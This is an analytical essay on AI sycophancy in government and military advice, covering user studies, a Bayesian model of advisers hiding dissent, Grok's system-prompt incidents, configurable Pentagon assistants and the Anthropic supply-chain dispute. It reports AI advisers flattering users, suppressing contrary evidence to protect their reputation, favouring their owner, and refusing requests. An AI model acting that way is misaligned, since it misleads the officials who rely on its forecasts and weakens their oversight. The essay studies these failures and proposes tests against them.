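After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one or a different one for a later task. For a randomly selected 1 per cent of them, one of these choices took effect. Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference was only marginally significant. The underlying model made a larger difference. People were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same assistant again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

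Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but this imbalance showed no clear rise since 2024. They conclude that market forces are unlikely to make AI advice more distorting, while Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy. These conclusions can both be true if the market keeps sycophancy at roughly its present level.

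### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict over what people prefer, largely because they compared different levels of sycophancy. In the Science paper's live chat, people preferred the affirming assistant, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, over a far more critical one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people slightly preferred the baseline assistant, which was about as sycophantic as commercial models, over a far more flattering one. Both results make sense if approval peaks near the current level of sycophancy, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest.

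A peak there would still be a problem for a government. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the affirming assistant to the neutral one, so the most popular level of sycophancy seems to be above neutral, at least for personal problems. Conlon and Schwardmann never offered an assistant less sycophantic than the baseline, so their participants could not choose a more candid one.

The kind of sycophancy probably matters too. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings separated into three factors, which were uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants tended to like chatbots they rated as excited and dislike those they rated as obsequious, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann's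 extra sentence increased both agreement and flattery in all 30 tasks, so their participants may have disliked only the flattery. A minister might quickly tire of an assistant that calls her plan brilliant but keep one that agrees with her in dry, professional prose.

Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the affirming assistant, while Conlon and Schwardmann's chose the more sycophantic one slightly less often and also gave it lower ratings. A difference between ratings and actual choices therefore doesn't explain the conflict. Little was at stake in either choice, since the first was hypothetical and the second had only a small chance of taking effect.

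The subject of the conversation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two of the papers dealt with people's own conduct and problems, while the third dealt mostly with money and forecasts. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but deciding how much of $3 to give a stranger is not much like hearing that you treated your sister badly. They warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved. None of the three papers tested both kinds of question with the same people and the same assistants, so it is unknown how much the subject matters.

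Before the minister has committed herself to the blockade, whether the adversary will back down is a forecasting question, and she may welcome a consideration she had missed. Once she has defended the blockade in parliament, advice that casts doubt on it also implies that she made a mistake, so the experiments on personal conflicts are probably a better guide.

### Why a rational minister may favour agreement

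A minister can favour agreement without being vain. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro explained why newspapers might slant their reports towards what readers already believe. A reader who can't check a report has to judge the newspaper's quality partly by how plausible its reports seem, and they seem more plausible when they fit what she has reason to think. She only wants to know which source is good, whereas the boss in Prendergast's theory of yes-men rewards agreement to make subordinates work.

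Suppose the minister is 70 per cent confident that the adversary will back down. Her AI adviser is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 75 per cent of the time). For now, both kinds report honestly.

An excellent adviser agrees with her whenever she is right, so it agrees 70 per cent of the time. An ordinary adviser agrees if both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, or if both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. It therefore agrees 60 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the adviser is excellent:

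After agreement: (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.54

After dissent: (0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.43

The minister is right to treat agreement as evidence of quality, because a better adviser agrees more often with someone who is usually right.

But this gives an ordinary adviser a reason to hide its dissent. Suppose its own analysis indicates that the adversary will stand firm. Given the minister's 70 per cent, the chance that the analysis is right is (0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.5625, so dissent is still the better forecast, but only slightly.

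If the truth comes out, the minister can judge the adviser by whether it was right. A correct answer raises the chance that the adviser is excellent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.571, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. An ordinary adviser's expected reputation is therefore 0.5625 × 0.571 = 0.321 if it dissents and 0.4375 × 0.571 = 0.250 if it agrees.

| Report by the ordinary adviser | Reputation if the truth stays hidden | Expected reputation if the truth comes out |
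|---|---|---|
| Honest dissent | 0.429 | 0.321 |
| Agreement | 0.538 | 0.250 |

An honest adviser loses 0.110 if the truth stays hidden and gains 0.071 if it comes out. If *q* is the chance that the truth comes out, honesty benefits the adviser on average when 0.071*q* > 0.110(1 − *q*), or when *q* exceeds about 61 per cent. For questions like the minister's, *q* may well be lower, since she may never impose the blockade.

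Even if the assistant does not care about its reputation, its supplier does. The advantage of always agreeing can become large over a series of questions. Suppose the minister asks ten unrelated questions, is 70 per cent confident each time and never learns the answers. Each agreement multiplies the minister's odds that the adviser is excellent by 0.70/0.60, so ten agreements raise the probability from 50 to 82 per cent. An excellent adviser would typically agree seven times and disagree three times, which would raise the probability to only 55 per cent.

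That calculation assumes that the minister never suspects flattery. She should suspect it if an adviser agrees with her ten times out of ten, because an excellent adviser would do so less than 3 per cent of the time. If she expects ordinary advisers to lean towards her, she is less impressed by agreement and more impressed by dissent. If the truth almost never comes out, these effects balance when an ordinary adviser suppresses one in four of its dissenting findings, so her suspicion limits the distortion but does not eliminate it.

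Her confidence matters too. If she thinks the odds are even, agreement and dissent are equally good for the adviser's reputation. If she is 90 per cent confident, an ordinary adviser with contrary evidence should still conclude that she is probably right, so it will answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question even if it isn't flattering her. The evidence should nevertheless reduce her confidence from 90 to 75 per cent, but she would learn that only if she asked for a probability.

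Gentzkow and Shapiro concluded that media bias shrinks when consumers receive independent evidence of the truth, and that competition between separately owned news outlets can also reduce it. A ministry could get some of that evidence by testing advisers on past questions whose answers are now known. It can also assign an adviser to dissent, so that it no longer takes the dissent as a sign of a poor adviser.

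A participant who believes she treated her sister fairly has some reason to think an assistant that agrees with her is more perceptive than one that disagrees. The experiments can't separate this inference from a liking for praise.

### Leaders as subjects

These studies recruited American adults through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were 43 years old on average, and 59 per cent had a college degree. None of the studies recruited ministers, commanders or their staff as a group.

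The studies give some reason to doubt that leaders would resist flattery better than these participants, even though leaders have had more practice with it. Cheng and colleagues found that personality, demographics and familiarity with AI made little difference to the effect on judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants got the same benefit from the baseline assistant whether or not they named sycophancy as a concern. However, the moderating effect was larger for people who used AI at least weekly, which would be encouraging if it also held for officials who use it every day.

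Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone as other people to several well-known biases, and more likely than others to persist with a failing course of action because of what they had already spent on it. That tendency would make an agreeable adviser more dangerous, but the experiment did not involve AI advice.

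The minister's circumstances also differ from those of the participants in these samples. Participants risked a few dollars or discussed a private quarrel, and no colleagues or political rivals were watching. A minister might want a record of the assistant's agreement to protect herself if the blockade fails, or she might want to avoid a written warning that an inquiry could later find. Either motive could lead her to choose an agreeable assistant even if she privately found a candid one more useful. Three weeks with an assistant that forgets every conversation is also a poor guide to several years with one that remembers her preferences.

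The participants had no control over their assistants' instructions either. All three research teams made their affirming assistants by giving an ordinary model a system prompt. Conlon and Schwardmann removed most of the baseline assistant's moderating effect by adding a single sentence, which their participants could not read or delete. A minister's staff may be able to add a similar sentence to the instructions of the minister's AI adviser.

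## Grok's instructions and what an aide can change in an official's assistant

The best-documented cases of people changing an assistant's politics through its system prompt come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. They involve a company and its owner, but a minister's aide could use the same method.

In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering confirmed it and said that an employee had added it without approval, thinking it would help. Apparently nobody ordered the change, and it is easy to infer that the employee was trying to please Musk.

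On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the country's white minority, in reply to unrelated questions on Musk's social network X. In one case, a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change bypassed the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

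xAI did not name the person or explain exactly how the edit had worked. Grok itself told users that it had instructions to accept the theory as real, and many people repeated this, but a model can invent an account of its own prompt. It was also unclear whether the edit explained another answer, in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified this.

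After Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler in July, xAI apologised on the 12th and blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had brought outdated code into use. It said experiments with the instructions had identified three lines as the main causes. One described Grok as unafraid to offend the politically correct, one told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and one told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings a conversation already showed, including hate speech. Outsiders had first blamed a different line, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI had deleted it. Outsiders could not repeat xAI's experiments, but if the company was right, an instruction that looks like advice on style can change the substance of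 an answer.

In the same week, users noticed that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about the Middle East. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this and found nothing in the prompt that called for it. He guessed that the model did this because it associated itself with its owner. xAI later gave a similar explanation, saying that when users asked for Grok's opinion, its reasoning led it to search for what Musk or the company had said. To correct this, the company changed the prompt's instructions to discourage it.

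The cause of the November episode is still uncertain. Around the release of Grok 4.1, users found that Grok praised Musk extravagantly and ranked him as the world's top human. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the chatbot. His explanation seems incomplete, because many users had only asked Grok to compare him with other famous people. The published prompt contained no obvious instruction to praise him, so outsiders could only guess about the role of the model's training.

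In several of these episodes, Grok favoured its owner rather than the person asking. That differs from sycophancy towards the user, but the two can coincide in a ministry, where the minister both uses the assistant and heads the organisation that configures it. The assistant could also favour her when her junior officials ask it to check her plan.

### What the published prompts revealed

After the May episode, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so the public could review every change, according to IT-Online. In July, this let outsiders read the line about politically incorrect claims and see xAI remove it.

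But xAI eventually blamed three other lines, which had reached the model through outdated code. A published file does not prove that the model receives only that text. It also does not show what the model learned in training, which may be why Grok searched for Musk's opinions and praised him.

The May edit came to light quickly because Grok brought up South Africa even in conversations about baseball. If the edit had applied only to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. An aide's instruction would probably be that narrow, and the aide would have permission to write it. A contract can require the supplier to disclose its own system prompt, but that would not reveal what the minister's office had added.

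### Grok in the US government

The Pentagon adopted Grok despite these incidents. In 2025 it awarded contracts worth $200 million each to xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to JTNC, a military networking office. The Pentagon announced xAI's contract within a week of the antisemitic posts. On 31 August 2026, it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, which until then had offered Google's Gemini. By then, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform, according to the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department).

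DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon's version of Grok is tailored for federal use. The launch announcement describes its features and its security accreditation for sensitive but unclassified information, but not its standing instructions. The 2025 episodes are therefore weak evidence of how this version will answer an officer's question, but they show that the developer's controls on prompt changes failed at least twice in four months.

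### Six places to change an answer

Several people may have influenced the answer before the minister types her question. The model works from instructions given by the supplier, the ministry and her private office, and the software can add passages from stored documents and notes from earlier conversations. Each entry in this invented example looks reasonable.

| Layer | Who usually controls it | Invented entry | Possible effect |
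|---|---|---|---|
| Developer prompt | The supplier | "Match the user's tone." | A confident question gets a confident answer |
| Agency prompt | The ministry's technology office | "Support published government policy." | Evidence that the policy is failing disappears |
| Office prompt | The minister's aides | "One recommendation, no caveats." | The odds of failure disappear |
| Stored documents | Whoever fills the folder | The navy's blockade plan, without the intelligence report on air resupply | The adversary seems unable to hold out |
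| Memory | The software, from past conversations | "Dislikes legal objections." | Legal risks move to the end or disappear |
| Choice of model | Procurement staff, then whoever opens the tool | The model whose last memo she praised | A model that suits her gets the question |

Developers commonly train models to follow the supplier's instructions over an office's when the two conflict. That gives little protection here, because an office's instruction to give "no caveats" does not openly conflict with a supplier's instruction to be truthful.

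Suppose the assistant's analysis gives a 40 per cent chance that the adversary will withdraw, a 35 per cent chance that it will wait out the blockade and a 25 per cent chance that it will attack the ships. An aide has told the assistant to state the most likely outcome without caveats, so it tells the minister that the adversary will probably withdraw. "Probably" is wrong, since the chance is below half. The assistant could accurately write "the most likely outcome is withdrawal", but the minister still would not learn that there is a one-in-four chance of an attack.

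A paired-prompt test that changes only the minister's view would miss this, because a minister who opposed the blockade would get the same answer. The tester has to run the same question with and without the aide's instruction.

"Take the minister's priorities as given" causes another problem when a priority specifies a method as well as a goal. If her priority is to end the occupation of the island, the assistant can still advise against a blockade. But if the office's list, which the aide may have written months earlier for a speech, says "end the occupation by blockade", the assistant will probably plan the blockade without assessing whether it would work.

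### What Pentagon staff can configure

Since March 2026, anyone on GenAI.mil has been able to build an assistant with Agent Designer, a Google tool that takes instructions in ordinary language. Staff can connect the assistant to their own data and share it with their teams "for immediate deployment", according to an announcement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that staff built more than 103,000 assistants in less than five weeks and used them 1.1 million times. That is only about 11 uses per assistant, so many were probably experiments or tools for one small office.

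Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and "staff estimates", which set out what an operation would require. Robert Malpass, a Pentagon official, welcomed staff being able to customize how they need information "processed, displayed, and built out into an operational workflow". Kelly (2026) adds in *Gemini for Government*, Google's account of the tool, that agents can draft read-aheads, the papers people receive before a meeting, and that staff already use Gemini to prepare briefing materials for leaders. A commander who never opens GenAI.mil may therefore still receive its output in a finished document that doesn't show the agent's instructions. Breaking Defense notes that a person should review each draft before submitting it, but that person may also have written the instructions.

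The other two products offer similar controls. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT Mil includes projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own saved instructions and files. Grok has customizable workspaces, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks". All three products on GenAI.mil are for unclassified work, so this does not show what staff can change in the systems commanders use for secret operations.

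Permissions determine whether someone who uses an assistant can also read its instructions. In the commercial versions of ChatGPT for organisations, any member can create a custom GPT. The creator can let a colleague chat with it, view its configuration or edit it, according to OpenAI's help pages. An aide could therefore give a minister a GPT that she can chat with but whose instructions she can't see.

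Google's commercial default is also permissive. The owner of an agent can share it with anyone in the organisation without approval, although administrators can require a review, according to Google Cloud's *Share an agent*. The review steps it lists cover who will get access, not the content of the agent's instructions. Colleagues can ask a shared agent about its source files even if they cannot open those files, so they may have no way of noticing that a report is missing. GenAI.mil may use stricter settings than either commercial product.

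Administrators have more power. They must enable staff-built agents before staff can use them, and they can transfer ownership of an agent to their own accounts. But they could hardly check every agent's instructions. Staff built 103,000 agents in five weeks, and at two minutes each, checking their instructions would take one person about 3,400 hours, or 86 working weeks.

Pentagon officials told Breaking Defense that they had plenty of safeguards, and Malpass praised the team that tests the safety and reliability of AI workflows. Another official cited the platform's authorization, which mainly concerns protecting information. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI affects its users' judgement. Suppliers may not be able to monitor this either. Anthropic's officials, for example, learned only afterwards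 that the military had used the company's tools to plan a raid into Venezuela in January 2026.

Staff can also choose which model's answer an official sees. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* notes that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". This is valuable if the commander sees all three. But suppose each model has a 40 per cent chance of supporting a plan, independently of the others. The chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, and an aide can put only the supportive answer in the briefing. If all three models use the same office instructions and the same folder, they aren't independent, and their agreement means less than it seems to. TechTarget advises building the opposing case in a clean session, with a different model or a prompt written by someone else.

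The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* says that the Army's platform also gives access to models from several suppliers. Anthropic's Claude is missing from the Pentagon's platform. The Pentagon had planned to offer it, but the two fell out over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was about what work Anthropic would let Claude do, but it also removed one possible source of dissenting advice from the platform.

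### How much instructions change the answers

The experiments on advice showed that an instruction can easily make an assistant more agreeable; Conlon and Schwardmann did it by adding one sentence. The best evidence that an instruction can also make an assistant less agreeable comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in the same study that found the gap between questions and statements.

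*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) started with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. It turned each into ten matching statements, which varied in how certain they sounded, whether the belief was "mine" or "the user's", and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them. Two models then graded the answers from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, including excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement.

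The researchers compared three ways of reducing sycophancy in a model's replies to statements: telling it to answer "without being sycophantic", telling it to rewrite the statement as a question and then answer that, and having a separate model do the rewriting and pass on only the question. Their statistical model gives each result on a log-odds scale. If two results differ by *d*, the odds that an answer scores above any given level of sycophancy differ by a factor of e^*d*. The last column below applies that formula to the published estimates.

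| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimate | Odds of a more sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | – |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 46% lower |
| Same model rewrites it as a question | 0.16 | 62% lower |
| Separate model rewrites it as a question | −0.55 | 81% lower |

The separate rewriter probably works best because it removes signs of how strongly the user holds the view before the question reaches the model that answers. For example, it changes a minister's "I am convinced that the adversary will back down" to "Will the adversary back down?" The answering model is then in the same position as Prendergast's analyst when he knows nothing of his boss's opinion.

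Replacing "I believe" with "the user believes" lowered the odds of a sycophantic answer by only about a fifth, while a plain instruction not to be sycophantic halved them on the same kind of statement. An aide who types "the minister believes" on a minister's behalf therefore gives her little protection.

The choice of model affected sycophancy about as much as the best of these treatments. Across the study, GPT-5's odds of giving a more sycophantic answer were 79 per cent lower than GPT-4o's, by the same calculation.

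Rewriting the minister's message would not help with most of the six layers. A separate model can remove her view from the message, but the answering model may still get it from the office prompt, memory or her stored speeches. The software would have to withhold those too, at least for the first assessment. Rewriting also cannot supply a report that nobody put in the folder.

The effect may also be smaller in a ministry. Dubois and colleagues tested single replies to synthetic prompts about personal matters, where the median score was already low, at 1 out of 15. The questions had no clear right answers, so the study measured how agreeable the replies were rather than how accurate. The researchers also warn that someone could misuse rewriting to make a model evasive when the user needs clear guidance.

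A minister is also likely to argue back, and tests of single replies cannot show how a model responds to that. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes a longer instruction to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer "merely because the user pushes back". *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), a study of longer conversations, uses a blunter instruction to be "skeptical of information that comes directly from the user". That would be a poor rule for a minister's assistant, because the minister may have read an intelligence report that the model has not seen. The assistant should change its forecast when she supplies evidence, but not when she only repeats herself.

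### When customization is legitimate

An office has good reasons to configure its assistant. A minister may have four minutes to read a paper before a meeting, and a warning repeated in every answer doesn't help her decide. If the cabinet has settled on a blockade, the official who schedules the ships needs a timetable, and an assistant that reopens the argument each morning wastes his time. Configuration also has a democratic justification, because voters elected the minister, not the model, to choose the government's aims. An assistant that ignored these reasons would also lose its users, perhaps to one that flatters them.

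None of these reasons requires the assistant to hide evidence. It can accept an aim without accepting a claim about what will achieve it. The minister can decide that the government wants the island back, but whether the blockade will get it back depends on the adversary. Even after the cabinet has decided, the government still needs to know if the adversary starts flying in supplies.

A tester can check whether an office's instructions shorten the assistant's answers or filter them by counting the points removed on each side. Suppose the tester runs 100 past questions without the instructions and finds 200 points in favour of the minister's preferred option and 150 against it. If the instructions only shorten the answers, the assistant might then give 80 points for and 60 against, which is the same ratio. If it gives 130 for and 10 against, the total is still 140, but the instructions have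 removed almost all the points against the option.

The count is not enough on its own, because the ratio can look fair even when the one fact that matters is missing. The tester should also check whether the stated probability has changed and whether the strongest objection is still there. For stored documents, the tester can add the missing report and see whether the recommendation changes. The tester can also ask the aide whether the instruction would stay if the evidence were favourable, because saving the minister's time doesn't explain leaving out casualty estimates only when they are high.

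The blockade office could keep nearly everything it wanted with a slightly longer instruction: "Accept the aim of ending the occupation. Give one recommendation in 100 words, the chance that it will work, and the strongest evidence against it." The minister would still get a short paper with a clear recommendation, but she would also learn that the chance of withdrawal is 40 per cent and that the adversary can resupply by air.

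## The US order that national security AI be steerable

An aide can change an AI assistant's instructions in a minute, but normally only the supplier can change the underlying model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives US agencies more control over that model. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role, so it applies to many of the people who prepare advice for a president or a commander. These agencies must ensure that every AI technology they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". If the minister's country copied these terms, an AI adviser that tends to agree with the minister could still meet all four requirements.

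| Term | Definition, slightly shortened | How an agreeable adviser could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions | It answers every question on time, and nobody has required accurate forecasts |
| Robustness | The ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | It agrees with the minister as consistently in a crisis as on a quiet day |
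| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Staff have given it the objective of supporting the blockade |
| Controllability | The ability to monitor operation and outcomes and take corrective action | Staff monitor it, but correct only the answers she dislikes |

None of the definitions mentions accuracy, though an agency could include it in what a system must do to "perform as required". The definition of steerability also doesn't specify who sets the objectives. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets the term as "steerable to the commander's intent". Such a system need not flatter the commander, who could make accurate forecasting the objective, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests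 showed that instructions can reduce sycophancy. But "internal behaviour" probably covers more than a prompt. The memorandum lets agencies customize commercial models or develop their own, so an agency could build a bias into the model itself, and publishing the prompt would not reveal it.

The memorandum also bars the national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias", a term it does not define. This could stop an agency from building a party's doctrine into its adviser. It would do little about the minister's forecast that an adversary will back down, because that forecast isn't an ideology.

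The main penalty applies to suppliers. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so an analyst who believed an agency had biased its own AI adviser could not sue under it.

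### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had already moved against suppliers' limits on use in an AI strategy memo dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wanted models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and benchmarks to measure how objective models are. The lawful-use clause concerns what the government may do with a model, so a supplier could not forbid the Pentagon from using its model to plan a lawful strike, but the model could still advise against the strike.

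Anthropic would not accept the clause in full. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the company's account from a court filing. According to that account, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, and Anthropic then agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy.

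The Pentagon says commanders could not be certain Claude would perform a lawful task when they needed it. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary from a conservative site, reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic developed Claude Gov, a version that could handle more of this work, but kept its two restrictions. A later disagreement over a sensitive operation abroad increased the Pentagon's concern.

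According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The government relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts, and the courts reached different results.

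In late August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under one statute was unlawful. She called the government's record "slim", and Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she found "unlawful retaliation". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin concluded officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. She saw no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

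The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that the department considered authorized and necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that this statute depends on what a supplier does, not why. It also rejected the retaliation claim, attributing the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not accept that a contractor creates this kind of risk by openly enforcing its own restrictions, according to ABC News.

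The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but the ruling leaves other federal agencies free to use it. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

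The disagreement about retaliation matters for AI advice. If the D.C. majority is right, suppliers have learned only that they must accept the Pentagon's terms of use. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic partly for public criticism, and other suppliers have reason to avoid displeasing officials in general. But the criticism came from Anthropic's executives, and neither court found that the government had punished the company for Claude's conclusions.

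### The argument for government control

Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a commander, but neither can remove the executives who decide what a model will refuse to do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that Lin had given too little weight in her ruling to the uncertainty created when a supplier of mission-critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Commanders can plan around a refusal only if they know about it before the operation starts.

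The argument for steerability is even stronger for advice than for refusals, because a refusal is visible, while a supplier might tilt a planning tool's assessments for months before anyone noticed. The Grok episodes showed that one employee could tell a chatbot to ignore sources critical of the company's owner. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the memorandum as part of an effort to prevent "corporate overreach".

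The memorandum also has some support from people who worked on earlier policy. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that he didn't see a dramatic break and approved of the emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, also saw more continuity than change, but questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy that emphasizes responsible AI. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the Biden-era framework prohibited some uses and required extra scrutiny of others, and that Trump replaced it with nothing comparable.

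Nguyen points out that government control does not settle who decides what counts as lawful, and he would give Congress the authority to set the limits. An AI adviser raises a further problem, because the minister's democratic authority covers the government's aims but not the facts about the adversary. If she can also control the adviser's forecast, she has no reason to ask for it.

### Whether suppliers will remove more than refusals

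Critics could instead argue that the same events may lead suppliers to make their models more agreeable as well as more willing to answer. Suppliers have seen a competitor lose its contracts over friction, and they can't be sure which kind of friction will offend next.

The wording of the rules gives this reading little direct support. Hegseth's clause targets limits on use. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), tells its clients that the termination clause is aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. An assistant that completes the minister's analysis has not limited how the government uses it, even if it concludes that the blockade will fail.

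An official could still stretch the text. Suppliers must respect policies that require AI systems to operate in accordance with "government policies, and guidance". This phrase most naturally refers to rules on matters such as security and permitted uses, but an official who disliked an adviser could describe its repeated criticism of a policy as a failure to follow that policy. How much room there is for this will depend on the contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government clearly wants to make contractors easier to remove, and that she was waiting to see the wording of the clause.

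Even a small risk of losing a contract might lead a supplier to soften its adviser. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth $200 million each. If a supplier thought that a blunt adviser raised its chance of losing such a contract by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $2 million, and softening the adviser might cost much less. If the buyer tests forecasts against known outcomes, however, bluntness helps the supplier whenever it is accurate.

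The January memo's plan for evaluating AI systems creates more direct pressure for agreeable advice than the lawful-use clause does. Hegseth ordered metrics of the systems' usage and "mission impact", which will mainly determine which systems are funded or retired. He also wanted feedback from operators "within days not years". Officials will have both the metrics and the feedback long before anyone can check a forecast. If they stopped using an adviser because it contradicted them, it could lose its funding without anyone invoking the termination clause. Including the accuracy of past forecasts in the measure of mission impact could offset this, but the memo does not specify such a measure.

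Testing whether making a model refuse less also makes it disagree less would require comparing versions of the same model. A tester could run paired prompts on a supplier's commercial and government versions, before and after the new contract terms took effect, with identical system prompts. Suppose both versions initially change their forecast to suit the user in 10 per cent of cases, but later the commercial version does so in 9 per cent and the government version in 15. The government version's rate would probably also have been about 9 per cent without the government work, so the 6-point gap suggests that something about that work made the model more agreeable.

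The tester would also have to separate agreement from willingness to answer. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about military threats and bends its forecast to agree with the user in 6 of the 60 it answers. The supplier then removes the refusals, and the model bends its forecast in 8 of the 40 questions it used to refuse. Its overall rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent, even though it still bends its forecast in 6 of the original 60. The tester would need to see a change on those 60 to conclude that removing refusals had made the model less candid on questions it already answered.

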